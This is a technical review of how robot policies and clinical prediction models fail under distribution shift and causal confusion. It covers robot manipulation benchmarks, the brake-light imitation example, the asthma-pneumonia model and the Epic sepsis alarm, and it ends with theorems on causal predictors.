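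LIBERO-PRO tests robot models by changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of instructions, the task and the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues tested three models, running 50 episodes per task. OpenVLA and π0 failed almost completely when objects changed places or the task changed. The third model, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on one of the four suites after objects had moved. In one scene, the experimenters removed a bottle of salad dressing, but the robot still reached for its usual place and closed its gripper on air. The robot also moved almost the same way when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

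### How far the scores have moved

LIBERO-Plus scores reported a year after the original study are very different. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports that its own model completed 87.8% of tasks and π0.5 completed 85.7%. The table compares these figures with the original study's results, also given as percentages of tasks completed.

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, retrained on perturbed scenes | π0.5 | ΔWAM |
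|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 97.6 | not given | 96.9 | 98.2 |
| Camera | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 75.4 | 60.9 |
| Starting pose | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 77.5 | 96.2 |
| Wording | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 85.6 | 91.2 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 96.9 | 86.8 |
| Background | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 96.4 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 58.4 |
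| All changes | 53.6 | 67.9 | 79.5 | 85.7 | 87.8 |

The 87.8% needs some caution because weighting the model's seven rates by the number of tasks of each kind gives 82.8%. The same calculation for π0.5 gives 85.6%, close to its reported total, so the ranking of the two models is doubtful. *ΔWAM* also mentions only "the official demonstrations" as training data, so it is unclear whether these included perturbed scenes.

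Other results clearly show progress. *E0.5* (2026) reports success on 8,905 of the 10,030 tasks, or 88.8%, for a model trained only on the unperturbed demonstrations. *CogACT2* (2026) reports that π0.5 reached 84.4% under the same condition. These models became much more robust without training on the test's perturbations, which is evidence against the claim that large learned models must fail whenever conditions change.

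Training on perturbed scenes helps further. Success rose from 86.7% to 92.0% for the model in *ZimaBlue* (2026) and from 80.2% to 91.8% for the one in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026). But the benefit depends on what the new scenes contain. Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, none of which changed the arm's starting pose. Success rose by 37 percentage points under camera changes but by only 9, to 30.3%, under changed starting poses. Training for one kind of robustness can also reduce another. In *VLA-Retain* (2026), tuning one model on new camera views lowered its success on noisy images from 93.7% to 87.6%.

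Changes in camera position and starting pose are still the hardest for several of these models. Even in *E0.5*, success is about 84% under these changes, compared with 98.5% when the lighting changes. *ViewDreamer* (2026) reports that when the camera moves more than 30 degrees, the success rate is only 24.6% for the baseline and 44.1% for the paper's own method. For ΔWAM, changes in object layout are even harder than changes in camera position or starting pose.

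### Moved objects, new tasks and combined changes

LIBERO-PRO remains harder. On its official leaderboard, π0.5 averages about 21% success when objects swap places and under 1% when the task changes. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports a possible flaw behind the under-1% figure. The usual software takes the instruction from a file name that the benchmark never updates, so a robot could receive the old instruction and then fail for not carrying out the new one. In a separate evaluation that used the correct instruction, π0.5 scored 26%, which is still poor but suggests it can sometimes follow a new request.

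Singh and Kanjilal moved the object to be picked up and tested π0.5 on 200 episodes at each distance. It succeeded every time in the original layout, about 60% of the time after a 14 cm shift, and about 10% of the time or less after a 28 cm shift. Their own model succeeded in 86.5% of episodes after a 28 cm shift in one direction and 49.5% in the other. It has about a sixteenth as many parameters as π0.5, but they trained it on more than 130,000 simulated runs in which the objects were moved at random. To check that their model was using the positions it perceived, they fed it wrong positions while leaving the camera images unchanged, and its success rate fell from 96.5% to 21.5%.

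Rearranged training data is not the only way to improve a robot's performance when conditions change. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model that practised only on unperturbed LIBERO tasks and succeeded on about 57% of the moved-object tests and about 57% of the changed-task tests. It did worse than π0.5 when only the wording or the objects' appearance changed. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) lists an average of 82.4% on LIBERO-PRO for a system in which a general language model plans the steps and a fixed robot policy carries them out.

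A newer benchmark shows how much a policy's score depends on which changes the designers chose. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 policies on 22 changes made before a run and 20 made during it. π0.5 fell from 93.3% to 66.7% with the changes made beforehand and to 73.8% with those made during the run. Training OpenVLA-OFT on data from LIBERO-Plus, which uses a different list of changes, brought no visible benefit on the changes made beforehand. That version scored 59.2%, against 59.3% for the version without the training.

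Policies that could handle changes separately also usually failed when certain changes were combined. Five policies each succeeded in at least 69% of runs under any one of four changes, but none succeeded in more than 13% under certain pairs and triples of those changes. A robot in a real kitchen is likely to meet a new camera angle, a moved bowl and evening light on the same day, so testing one change at a time can make a policy look far more reliable than it is.

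Fine-tuning on a small amount of well-chosen data can still greatly improve a robot's performance under changed conditions, provided that somebody has foreseen the change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* fine-tuned π0.5 on eight tasks with ten runs per task, then tested it on different tasks under five families of change. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. With an obstacle in the arm's path, it rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, but with a recalibrated camera it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

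All of these results come from simulation. On a physical robot with unfamiliar placement, light and backgrounds, *WLA³* (2026) reports 81.9% for its own model and 66.2% for π0.5. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained models on a real arm to rotate a carrot and push back a banana. π0.5 did both almost perfectly but failed when told to rotate the banana, a combination that was not in its training. Their own model, designed to keep movements and objects separate, could rotate the banana.

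These benchmarks score all failures the same way, whether or not they could injure someone. A gripper that closes on air counts the same as one that closes where a person's hand now rests.

### X-rays from another hospital

In the best-known clinical case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems and tested them at a third (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, 2018). Pneumonia was present in 34% of the training images from Mount Sinai in New York and about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, apparently from differences in how the systems produced their images.

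Knowing which hospital system an image came from was enough to score well. The usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so chance gives 0.5. Rating every Mount Sinai image as riskier than every image from the other system, without examining the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. The trained network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 at Indiana University, where the hospital's identity was of no use for ranking patients.

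The network may still have learned something about pneumonia, since 0.815 is well above chance, but the drop shows that part of its internal score came from recognising the hospital. Adding images from a second hospital had created this shortcut. Pooling helps a model generalise only if the hospitals see the disease at similar rates or the training method accounts for the difference.

Later evidence covers changes over time as well as differences between sites. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 inpatients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicted the risk of death. They traced harmful shifts to patients' demographics, the type of hospital, the route of admission and laboratory tests. Retraining the model when a monitoring system detected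 a shift improved its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. The study's scale makes it stronger evidence than a comparison of two sites. But because it used past records, it shows how a model's predictions would have deteriorated, not how many patients would have received worse treatment as a result.

### Failing without a warning

Distribution shift threatens safety as well as accuracy because the system usually behaves as if nothing had changed. People can work around a machine they know is unreliable in the dark or with children, but they may not notice a failure if the machine behaves as usual. The arm that reached for the missing bottle, for example, moved just as it would have towards a real one.

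The confidence figures that many models produce are a poor safeguard, because they can rise as inputs become less like the training data. In a simple risk model, $x$ might be a patient's blood lactate in millimoles per litre and the predicted risk $1/(1+e^{-(x-3)})$. A patient with a lactate of 2 then has a predicted risk of 27%. If a new laboratory reports the same sample in milligrams per decilitre, the number becomes 18, and the model gives a risk of more than 99.9999%. This prediction is more confident than any the model made before, even though no patient in the training data had a reading like that.

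Researchers have therefore built separate detectors, which score how unfamiliar an input is and raise an alarm above some threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared many of them on photographs. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, a detector based on the classifier's own confidence picked out the unfamiliar one about 85% of the time when its subject was very different from the training classes, and about 76% when it was similar. One of the stronger methods, which adjusts the network's internal activity before scoring, reached about 96% on the very different images but only 78% on the similar ones. These are laboratory figures for photographs, and newer detectors may do better, but the pattern is a concern for safety. A detector is more likely to miss a chest X-ray from a slightly different scanner than a foot X-ray sent to a chest model, an error that a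 radiologist would probably notice anyway.

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar cases were rare. Suppose 10 in 10,000 patients are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will raise about 509 alarms, of which 9 or 10 are real. Staff who have to check about fifty false alarms for every real one may well stop checking.

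Hospitals can instead monitor whole groups of patients, as Subasri and colleagues did, which makes gradual drift easier to see. Their method did not need patients' outcomes, so it could raise an alarm before deaths revealed that a model was bad. But it cannot protect the first patients affected, and no method that uses only inputs can detect a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ while $P(X)$ stays the same. If a hospital adopts a new treatment and the same kinds of patients keep arriving, the inputs look normal while the predictions become wrong. Detecting this requires outcomes, which take three months to arrive for a model of 90-day survival.

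An alarm is useful only if the machine then does something safer. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested several responses to mid-run disturbances whose timing the experimenters already knew. Pausing raised the success rate by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of the five policies but lowered it by 16 points for the fifth. Replaying the movements from an undisturbed run made all five worse on average. Pausing does little harm on a simulated tabletop, but it is much riskier for a robot arm supporting a patient's weight or a pump delivering the drug that keeps a patient's blood pressure up.

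## When a learner mistakes effects for causes

Some failures begin in scenes that look familiar, so no detector of unusual inputs would catch them. The learner has come to rely on a cue that accompanies the right action in its training data but stops indicating that action once the learner takes over from the expert.

### A light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This works almost perfectly in the recordings, because a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next. When the network itself drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the car keeps going even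 if a pedestrian steps out. In the same example, an identical network trained with the dashboard covered drives well.

The pedestrian makes the driver brake, and braking switches on the light, but the network treats the light as the cause of the braking. This error is called causal confusion. According to De Haan and colleagues, a telltale sign is that the policy gets worse when it receives more information.

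Developers usually test a policy on recordings held out of its training. These come from the same driver, so the light predicts braking as well in them as it did in training. Suppose a ten-minute recording has 6,000 frames, and the driver presses or releases the brake 60 times. A policy that copies the state of the light is wrong only in those 60 frames, so it is 99% accurate. A policy that responds to the road but brakes a little earlier or later than the driver might differ from the driver in 120 frames and score 98%. Choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore favor the first policy, even though it would never start to brake when driving the car.

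In the recordings, $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$ is close to 1. Safe driving depends instead on $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{do}(\text{light on}))$, the chance that the driver would brake if somebody switched on the light by hand. That chance is no higher than with the light off.

### Adding the previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations from a program that already performed the task well. One network also received that program's previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit printed on the game screen.

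As the number of demonstrations grew, the networks trained without the extra information scored closer to the expert, while those given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the digit predicted the expert's moves in held-out games better than the network that didn't, but it played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also report figures from a study by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in a near-photorealistic video game. Giving the network the car's recent positions lowered its perplexity, an error score, from 0.989 to 0.834 on held-out recordings. But average collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49, and the car covered 46% less distance. The collision counts varied widely (±2.55 without the history and ±5.72 with it), so the size of the increase is uncertain.

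Developers can't simply leave out past observations, because a single camera image does not show how fast anything is moving. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied this problem in six simulated robots that received only their joint positions. A network can work out the robot's speed from two successive observations, but it can also work out the expert's previous action. In all six tasks, the learner's actions were easier to predict from its own past actions than the expert's were from the expert's past actions, and the learners that repeated themselves most tended to score worst. One walking robot kept its right knee straight until it fell over, and some simulated cheetahs never started moving.

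### Choosing among a billion causal graphs

Analysing the recordings can fail to reveal the true causes. De Haan and colleagues tried a standard test on MountainCar, which measures how much information a variable carries about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. The two real causes carried almost none (0.013 and 0.019 bits), and the misleading variable carried slightly more (0.027). The test fails because the laws of motion fix the car's present position and speed, given its previous state and action. The present state therefore adds no information once those are known, even though the expert uses it to decide.

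Their remedy therefore collects new evidence, in four steps.

1. Split the input into separate factors. For the Atari games, another network compresses each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Ideally, each number describes one thing, such as the height of the ball.

2. Treat every factor as a possible cause. Each of $n$ factors either influences the expert's action or does not, which gives $2^n$ candidate graphs. With 30 factors there are more than a billion.

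3. Train one policy to cover all the graphs. Write a graph $G$ as a list of ones and zeros, one for each factor. For each training example, the program draws a random $G$, blanks out the factors marked zero and tells the network which ones are missing. The policy for graph $G$ is then
$$\pi_G(X) = f(X \odot G,\; G),$$
where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

4. Find the best graph by trial runs or expert queries. In a trial run, the program picks a graph, lets its policy attempt the task and records the total reward. A linear regression on these results gives every factor a weight, so the program estimates 30 weights and never has to test a billion graphs. It then tries graphs with highly weighted factors more often. With expert queries, it looks for states in which the candidate policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do there and scores each graph by its agreement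 with the answers.

In the brake-light example, a useful query would show the expert an empty road with the light on. The expert would not brake, which is evidence against every graph that treats the light as a cause of braking.

On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs recovered most of the lost performance, and the method identified the true causes. Trial runs also helped in all three Atari games. Expert queries worked on MountainCar and Hopper with far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to get similar results. But expert queries failed on the Atari games, possibly because agreeing with the expert is a poor measure of how well a policy plays.

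The trial runs are a safety problem because the policy that relies on the brake light has to drive before anyone can discover that it gets a low reward. This is acceptable in a simulator that reproduces the fault, but on a public road or a hospital ward it would bring back the harmful trial and error that imitation learning was supposed to avoid.

### Missing causes or too little data?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that these failures occur but reject the causal diagnosis. They point out that the learner in these experiments can observe every relevant variable, so no hidden variable confounds the data. With unlimited recordings of every combination of road and light, a flexible enough network would learn to watch the road, because it would see many frames in which a pedestrian had just appeared and the light was still off. Real datasets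 contain few such frames, so a network that gets them wrong loses very little accuracy.

On this account, feedback causes the failure. If the network brakes by mistake, the light comes on and the network keeps braking. The light predicts the right action very well while the expert drives, but that relation changes once the network's own mistakes can turn the light on.

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three kinds. In the easy kind, the network is capable of representing the expert's policy, and enough data will drive its error rate $\varepsilon$ to zero. In the hard kind, it cannot represent that policy and may reach states that the expert never visited. Errors can then compound to $\varepsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps, and avoiding this requires repeated questions to the expert. In the intermediate kind, the network still cannot copy the expert exactly, but it visits no state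 more than $C$ times as often as the expert did. The extra cost of plain copying is then at most

$$\min(TCu\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon),$$

where $u$ limits how much one wrong action can add to the total cost. For $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $C = 5$ and $u = 1$, the limit is 0.5, compared with 10 in the hard case. A simulator can remove the factor $C$ by showing which states the learner reaches, so that training can give more weight to the expert's old recordings of those states. This needs no new questions to the expert.

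The two diagnoses lead to different advice:

| Proposed cure | De Haan and colleagues | Spencer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| More recordings of the expert | Unreliable, because the misleading cue remains just as predictive | Enough in easy problems, but not in hard ones |
| Questions to the expert | A few well-chosen ones can identify the causes | They work by covering the states the learner reaches, and hard problems need many |
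| Trial runs in a simulator | They show which causal graph earns the most reward | They show how to reweight the old recordings |

Spencer and colleagues also trained networks on 25 demonstrations per task, with and without the previous action as an input. On MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had found harm, the extra input made little difference (the score was −105.4 with it and −107.8 without). Scores on four other tasks also changed little. Scores fell from 5,349 to 4,451 on a walking task and from 3,353 to 2,920 for a four-legged robot, but the spread between runs was larger than either drop. At least some of the original failures therefore seem to come from how the networks were trained. These benchmarks were too easy to show whether the reweighting method helps.

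Later experiments give the causal remedy only limited support. Wen and colleagues could run it on four of their six tasks, and it scored below plain copying on all four. They attribute the low scores to the step that splits the input into factors. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) used 27 Atari games that displayed the previous action to test the remedy's random blanking without its trial runs. Blanking averaged 71.7% of a human player's score, compared with 73.2% for plain copying, so blanking alone appears to achieve little. A method that hid whole objects at random during training reached 105.6%.

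Other researchers skip the search for causes and target a cue they already suspect. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system whose developers hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples. Wen and colleagues found that a similar method worked poorly on their robots. They did better by training the network to discard information about the previous action that didn't help predict the next one, which raised the score on their walking task from 592 to 1,296. DAgger reached 701 with 100 expert queries and 2,170 with 1,000, close to the expert's 2,428. These results fit Spencer and colleagues' view that an expert's help is valuable because it covers the states the learner reaches, and that harder tasks need a lot of it.

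Both sides agree that a network can't learn the cause of an action from data that doesn't record it. If a driver brakes for a siren that the recording equipment didn't pick up, no amount of such data will teach a network to brake for sirens. Hospital records have many such gaps, since a doctor may act on a patient's colour or breathing without writing it down.

### Distracting cubes and swapped cameras

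Larger robot models have the same weakness. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a red cube and pass it from one arm to the other. Six irrelevant cubes always lay in the same places during training. A standard imitation policy called ACT completed 89% of transfers with these cubes present but 23% after the experimenters removed them. It still touched the red cube 87% of the time, so most failures came later in the task.

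Their own method, Causal-ACT, adapts the remedy of de Haan and colleagues. It blanks out features inside the image-processing network and uses trial runs to choose which ones to keep. It completed 96% of transfers with the extra cubes and 82% without them. Choosing the features at random still gave 48%, so the search for the right features accounts for only part of the improvement. There are 153,600 features, so the trial runs can test only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

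Ordinary ACT did even better, at 91%, when its training scenes contained between one and six extra cubes in varying positions and colours. The robot coped with scenes that had no extra cubes, although it had not trained on any. Variety in the number of cubes seems to have mattered most, because success was only 34% when training always used the maximum number. Causal-ACT's advantage is that it needs no new demonstrations, but it needs trial runs and a way to score them.

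In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (September 2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues tested whether a robot follows its instructions or its camera angle. During training, the robot saw one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right. They then swapped the views. A standard vision-language-action model never completed the task it was told to do. It scored 0.73 for performing tasks from the group it had seen from that camera angle in training, where a lower score means less reliance on the angle. A robot that competently does the wrong task is harder for a person nearby to anticipate than one that stalls.

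Kim and colleagues then trained a model to separate information about the task from information about the view, using videos with altered camera positions, surroundings and image quality. Success under swapped views rose to 58%, and the shortcut score fell to 0.05. The method depends on knowing in advance which features of a scene should not matter. Another drawback is weaker performance on ordinary LIBERO tasks, where the model succeeded 81.6% of the time, compared with 95.3% for OpenVLA-OFT.

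### A shortcut built into the training target

If Spencer and colleagues are right, enough data should cure many of these failures. A November 2026 paper by Guo, Dong and colleagues, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), describes a case in which the shortcut remains however much data the learner has. A large robot model stays fixed, and a small add-on network learns to correct it from human takeovers. If the large model proposes the action $a_b$ and the person does $a_h$ instead, the add-on's training target is the difference,

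$$\Delta^* = a_h - a_b .$$

It seems natural to show the add-on the action it has to correct. But if the add-on receives $a_b$ and outputs $\Delta$, its error is

$$\Delta - \Delta^* = (a_b + \Delta) - a_h ,$$

which is also the error of a policy that ignores the division of labour and tries to produce $a_h$ directly. Every solution to one problem corresponds to a solution to the other, for any training set. Suppose the large model wants to move 3 mm to the right and the operator moves 2 mm to the left. Counting right as positive, the target is −5. The add-on can get −3 by reversing the sign of its input, and must then work out the remaining −2, the operator's entire movement, from the camera images. It has to learn the whole task from a handful of takeovers, in exactly the situations where a much larger model failed.

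Guo and colleagues solve this by hiding the proposed action from the add-on. With two hours of human data, their system raised the success rate of a real robot inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%. That gain is for the complete system over the uncorrected model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the action.

The theorem is correct but narrower than it may sound. More data cannot remove the equivalence, but with enough takeovers the add-on could learn the operator's movements so well that the shortcut would do little harm. Hiding the proposed action does not fully block the shortcut either, because the large model computes that action from images the add-on also sees, and a powerful enough add-on could reconstruct it. The practical lesson applies to small networks trained on few corrections, which is the usual situation when a robot has just arrived at a new site.

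### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known clinical counterpart, a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The data covered 14,199 patients. A neural network predicted deaths best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

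A model that produced readable rules learned from patient data that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, but this was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. The researchers feared that a neural network trained on the same data had learned the same rule, along with others that nobody could see, so they chose logistic regression even though it was less accurate.

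Suppose a hospital sends every pneumonia patient with asthma to intensive care, where 6% of them die. With ordinary care, 20% would die. Among pneumonia patients without asthma, 11% die, so the hospital's records show a lower death rate for patients with asthma. A model that predicts a 6% risk for them will be accurate on held-out records, because those patients also received intensive care. If the hospital then uses the prediction to send patients with asthma home, their risk rises to at least 20%. The decision required $P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, \text{do}(\text{ordinary care}))$, but the model estimated $P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma})$ under the hospital's existing practice.

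Caruana and colleagues advocate models that display the contribution of each factor as a curve that doctors can inspect and correct. Their model also showed asthma as protective, and its AUC was about 0.86, so readability reduced accuracy only slightly in this case. But a doctor still has to notice that a curve is wrong. Deleting asthma from the data may not help either, because a model could infer asthma from inhaler prescriptions, just as it could infer braking from the brake light.

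### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Epic, an American company that sells medical record software, released a sepsis warning model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model regularly updated each patient's risk score so that staff could act early. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect an infection.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* describes a 2024 study of 77,000 adults in the university's hospitals, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Dutta, McMurry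 and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite an AUC of 0.47 from the same study for predictions made before treatment began.

Sepsis is also harder to recognise early, so the fall in accuracy alone does not prove that the model was following the doctors. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. But Epic's second version, released in 2022, suggests that the difficulty of recognising sepsis early does not fully explain the fall.

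*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, again higher than the old version's. The records therefore contained useful early signs that the original model had not used. Each site had tuned the new version on its own past patients, which may account for part of the improvement.

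Dutta and colleagues tested the new version on 198,494 visits without showing its scores to staff. Its AUC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they excluded predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics. For predictions made before the first lactate test, however, the AUC was only 0.75. The model may still be picking up some of the doctors' suspicions. But another measure, which tends to rise when sepsis is more common among the patients compared, went up from 0.24 to 0.38. The restriction may therefore have left a sicker group, in which sepsis is harder to tell apart from other illnesses.

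False alarms remain common. In the study by Wong and colleagues, at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The definition of sepsis depends partly on what doctors do, since a patient counts as having a suspected infection only after a culture and antibiotics. The definition therefore misses cases that nobody recognised or treated, and an alarm that prompts a doctor to order both can make the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The scores could not have had this effect in the study by Dutta and colleagues, because staff never saw them.

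By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. Neither 2026 study measured whether the alarms save lives. Dutta and colleagues mention one before-and-after study that found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis with an alert based on Epic's model. They consider the study highly vulnerable to bias, because staff looking harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which patients are more likely to survive anyway.

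## Why causal predictors should survive change

A brake light and an antibiotic order both result from a decision someone has already made, so they predict well only while that person keeps making the decisions. Supporters of causal learning propose predicting an outcome from its direct causes instead. A theorem supports this approach, but its assumptions often don't hold in clinics or for robots.

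### A command and a sensor

Suppose a controller orders a robot arm to move a distance $X_1$. Friction makes the actual movement, $Y$, a little different, and a sensor on the arm gives a reading, $X_2$. In arbitrary units, with every quantity measured from its average:

$$Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2,$$

where $X_1$ has variance 1, $N_Y$ has variance 1 and $N_2$ has variance 0.25. The command is a direct cause of the movement, and the reading is an effect of it.

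The best estimate of $Y$ from both inputs weights each by its precision, which is one divided by its noise variance. The command has precision 1 and the sensor has precision 4, so the estimate is $0.2X_1 + 0.8X_2$, with an average squared error of $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. The best estimate from the command alone is $X_1$, with an average squared error of 1.0.

Now the sensor breaks and returns random numbers with variance 4, which amounts to an intervention on $X_2$. The error of the two-input predictor becomes

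$$0.8^2 \times 1 + 1 + 0.8^2 \times 4 = 4.2 .$$

The command-only predictor's error is still 1.0, because its formula does not contain $X_2$. More extreme readings of $X_2$ would raise the two-input predictor's error without limit.

### The worst-case theorem

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a general version of this result. Let $S$ be a set of inputs for which $P(Y \mid X_S)$ is the same in every environment, and let $f_S(x) = E[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$ be the predictor that uses only those inputs. Then

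$$f_S \in \arg\min_f \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; E_P\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big],$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ contains all distributions that leave $P(Y \mid X_S)$ unchanged, apart from some technical exclusions. In words, no other continuous function of the inputs has a smaller worst-case error.

The direct causes of $Y$ form such a set if there are no hidden confounders and the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than $Y$. The equation that produces $Y$ from its causes then stays the same even when the other equations change. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) traces this idea to a 1943 paper by the economist Trygve Haavelmo.

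The proof constructs a bad environment for any rival predictor $f$. It starts from any environment in $\mathcal{P}$ and breaks the link between the inputs outside $S$ and everything else, as if somebody had shuffled the sensor readings among the trials. Shuffled readings carry no information about $Y$, so $f$ does no better than $f_S$ there. The shuffling doesn't change the error of $f_S$, which never uses the readings. So for every environment, there is another in which the error of $f$ is at least as large as the error of $f_S$ in the first. In the example, shuffling the readings gives the two-input predictor an error of 3.08, against 1.0 for the predictor that uses the command alone.

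The theorem guarantees stable behaviour under changed conditions, but the guarantee can be weak. If friction had a variance of 100, the command-only predictor would still have the lowest worst-case error, but that error would be 100. The theorem also assumes that $E[Y \mid X_S]$ is known for every value of the causes, including values missing from the training data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues mostly assume a linear relation, which lets them extrapolate, but a straight line may be badly wrong for a drug dose ten times higher than any in the records.

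### The price when nothing changes

While the sensor works, ignoring it makes the error five times as large. If the sensor fails in a fraction $q$ of trials, the two-input predictor has an average error of $0.2 + 4q$, which is below 1.0 when $q$ is under 20%. Most engineers would therefore keep the sensor unless a single very bad estimate could injure someone. They could also monitor the sensor over many trials and stop using it once it fails. The theorem covers only fixed rules that treat each trial separately, so it leaves open whether such a system would beat both predictors.

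Using only direct causes would lose more predictive information in medicine, where symptoms, blood tests and X-rays are effects of disease. A diagnosis might use a patient's exposure to an infection and ignore the test for it. The theorem only requires $S$ to have a stable relation to the outcome, so a blood test can belong to $S$ if it keeps working in the same way and the disease stays equally common. The advantage of causes is that there is a reason to expect their relation to the outcome to last.

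Predicting from causes can also be better on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a system like the arm, in which the strength of the link between $Y$ and its effect varies at random between environments. If the strength varies around zero, the causal predictor's average error is at least as low as that of a predictor trained on all the data with every input. If it varies around some other value, as it would for a sensor that works in nearly every factory, the causal predictor is guaranteed to do better only if the variation is large enough.

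### When the assumptions fail

The theorem does not cover changes in how the outcome itself arises. Suppose a person leans on the arm and pushes it 3 units further than the command and friction would have taken it. The command-only predictor's error rises from 1.0 to 10, while the two-input predictor's error rises only from 0.2 to 0.56, because the sensor registers the push. The command-only predictor is therefore much more dangerous when somebody touches the arm, even though it is safer when the sensor breaks. In a clinic, a new treatment can similarly change how the outcome arises, and recent test results may then predict it better than the old causes do.

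A hidden confounder causes a different problem. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use a system that could describe blood pressure and heart damage:

$$X = A + H + N_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + N_Y .$$

Let $X$ be blood pressure, $Y$ heart damage, and $H$ undiagnosed kidney disease, which raises blood pressure and directly harms the heart. The variable $A$ is $+1$ where the local diet is salty and $-1$ where it is not. $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1.

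One extra unit of blood pressure, $X$, causes one extra unit of damage, so the causal predictor is $X$. Ordinary regression gives $1.67X$, because high blood pressure is also a sign of kidney disease. In the training population, ordinary regression has an error of 3.7 and the causal predictor 5.0. If the average level of kidney disease rises by 2 units, these errors increase to 10.8 and 21. In a related example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the causal predictor does worse than ordinary regression whatever the size of the shift in the hidden confounder. Robots can have hidden confounders too, such as an unrecorded heavy load that can make the motors work harder and a grasp more likely to slip.

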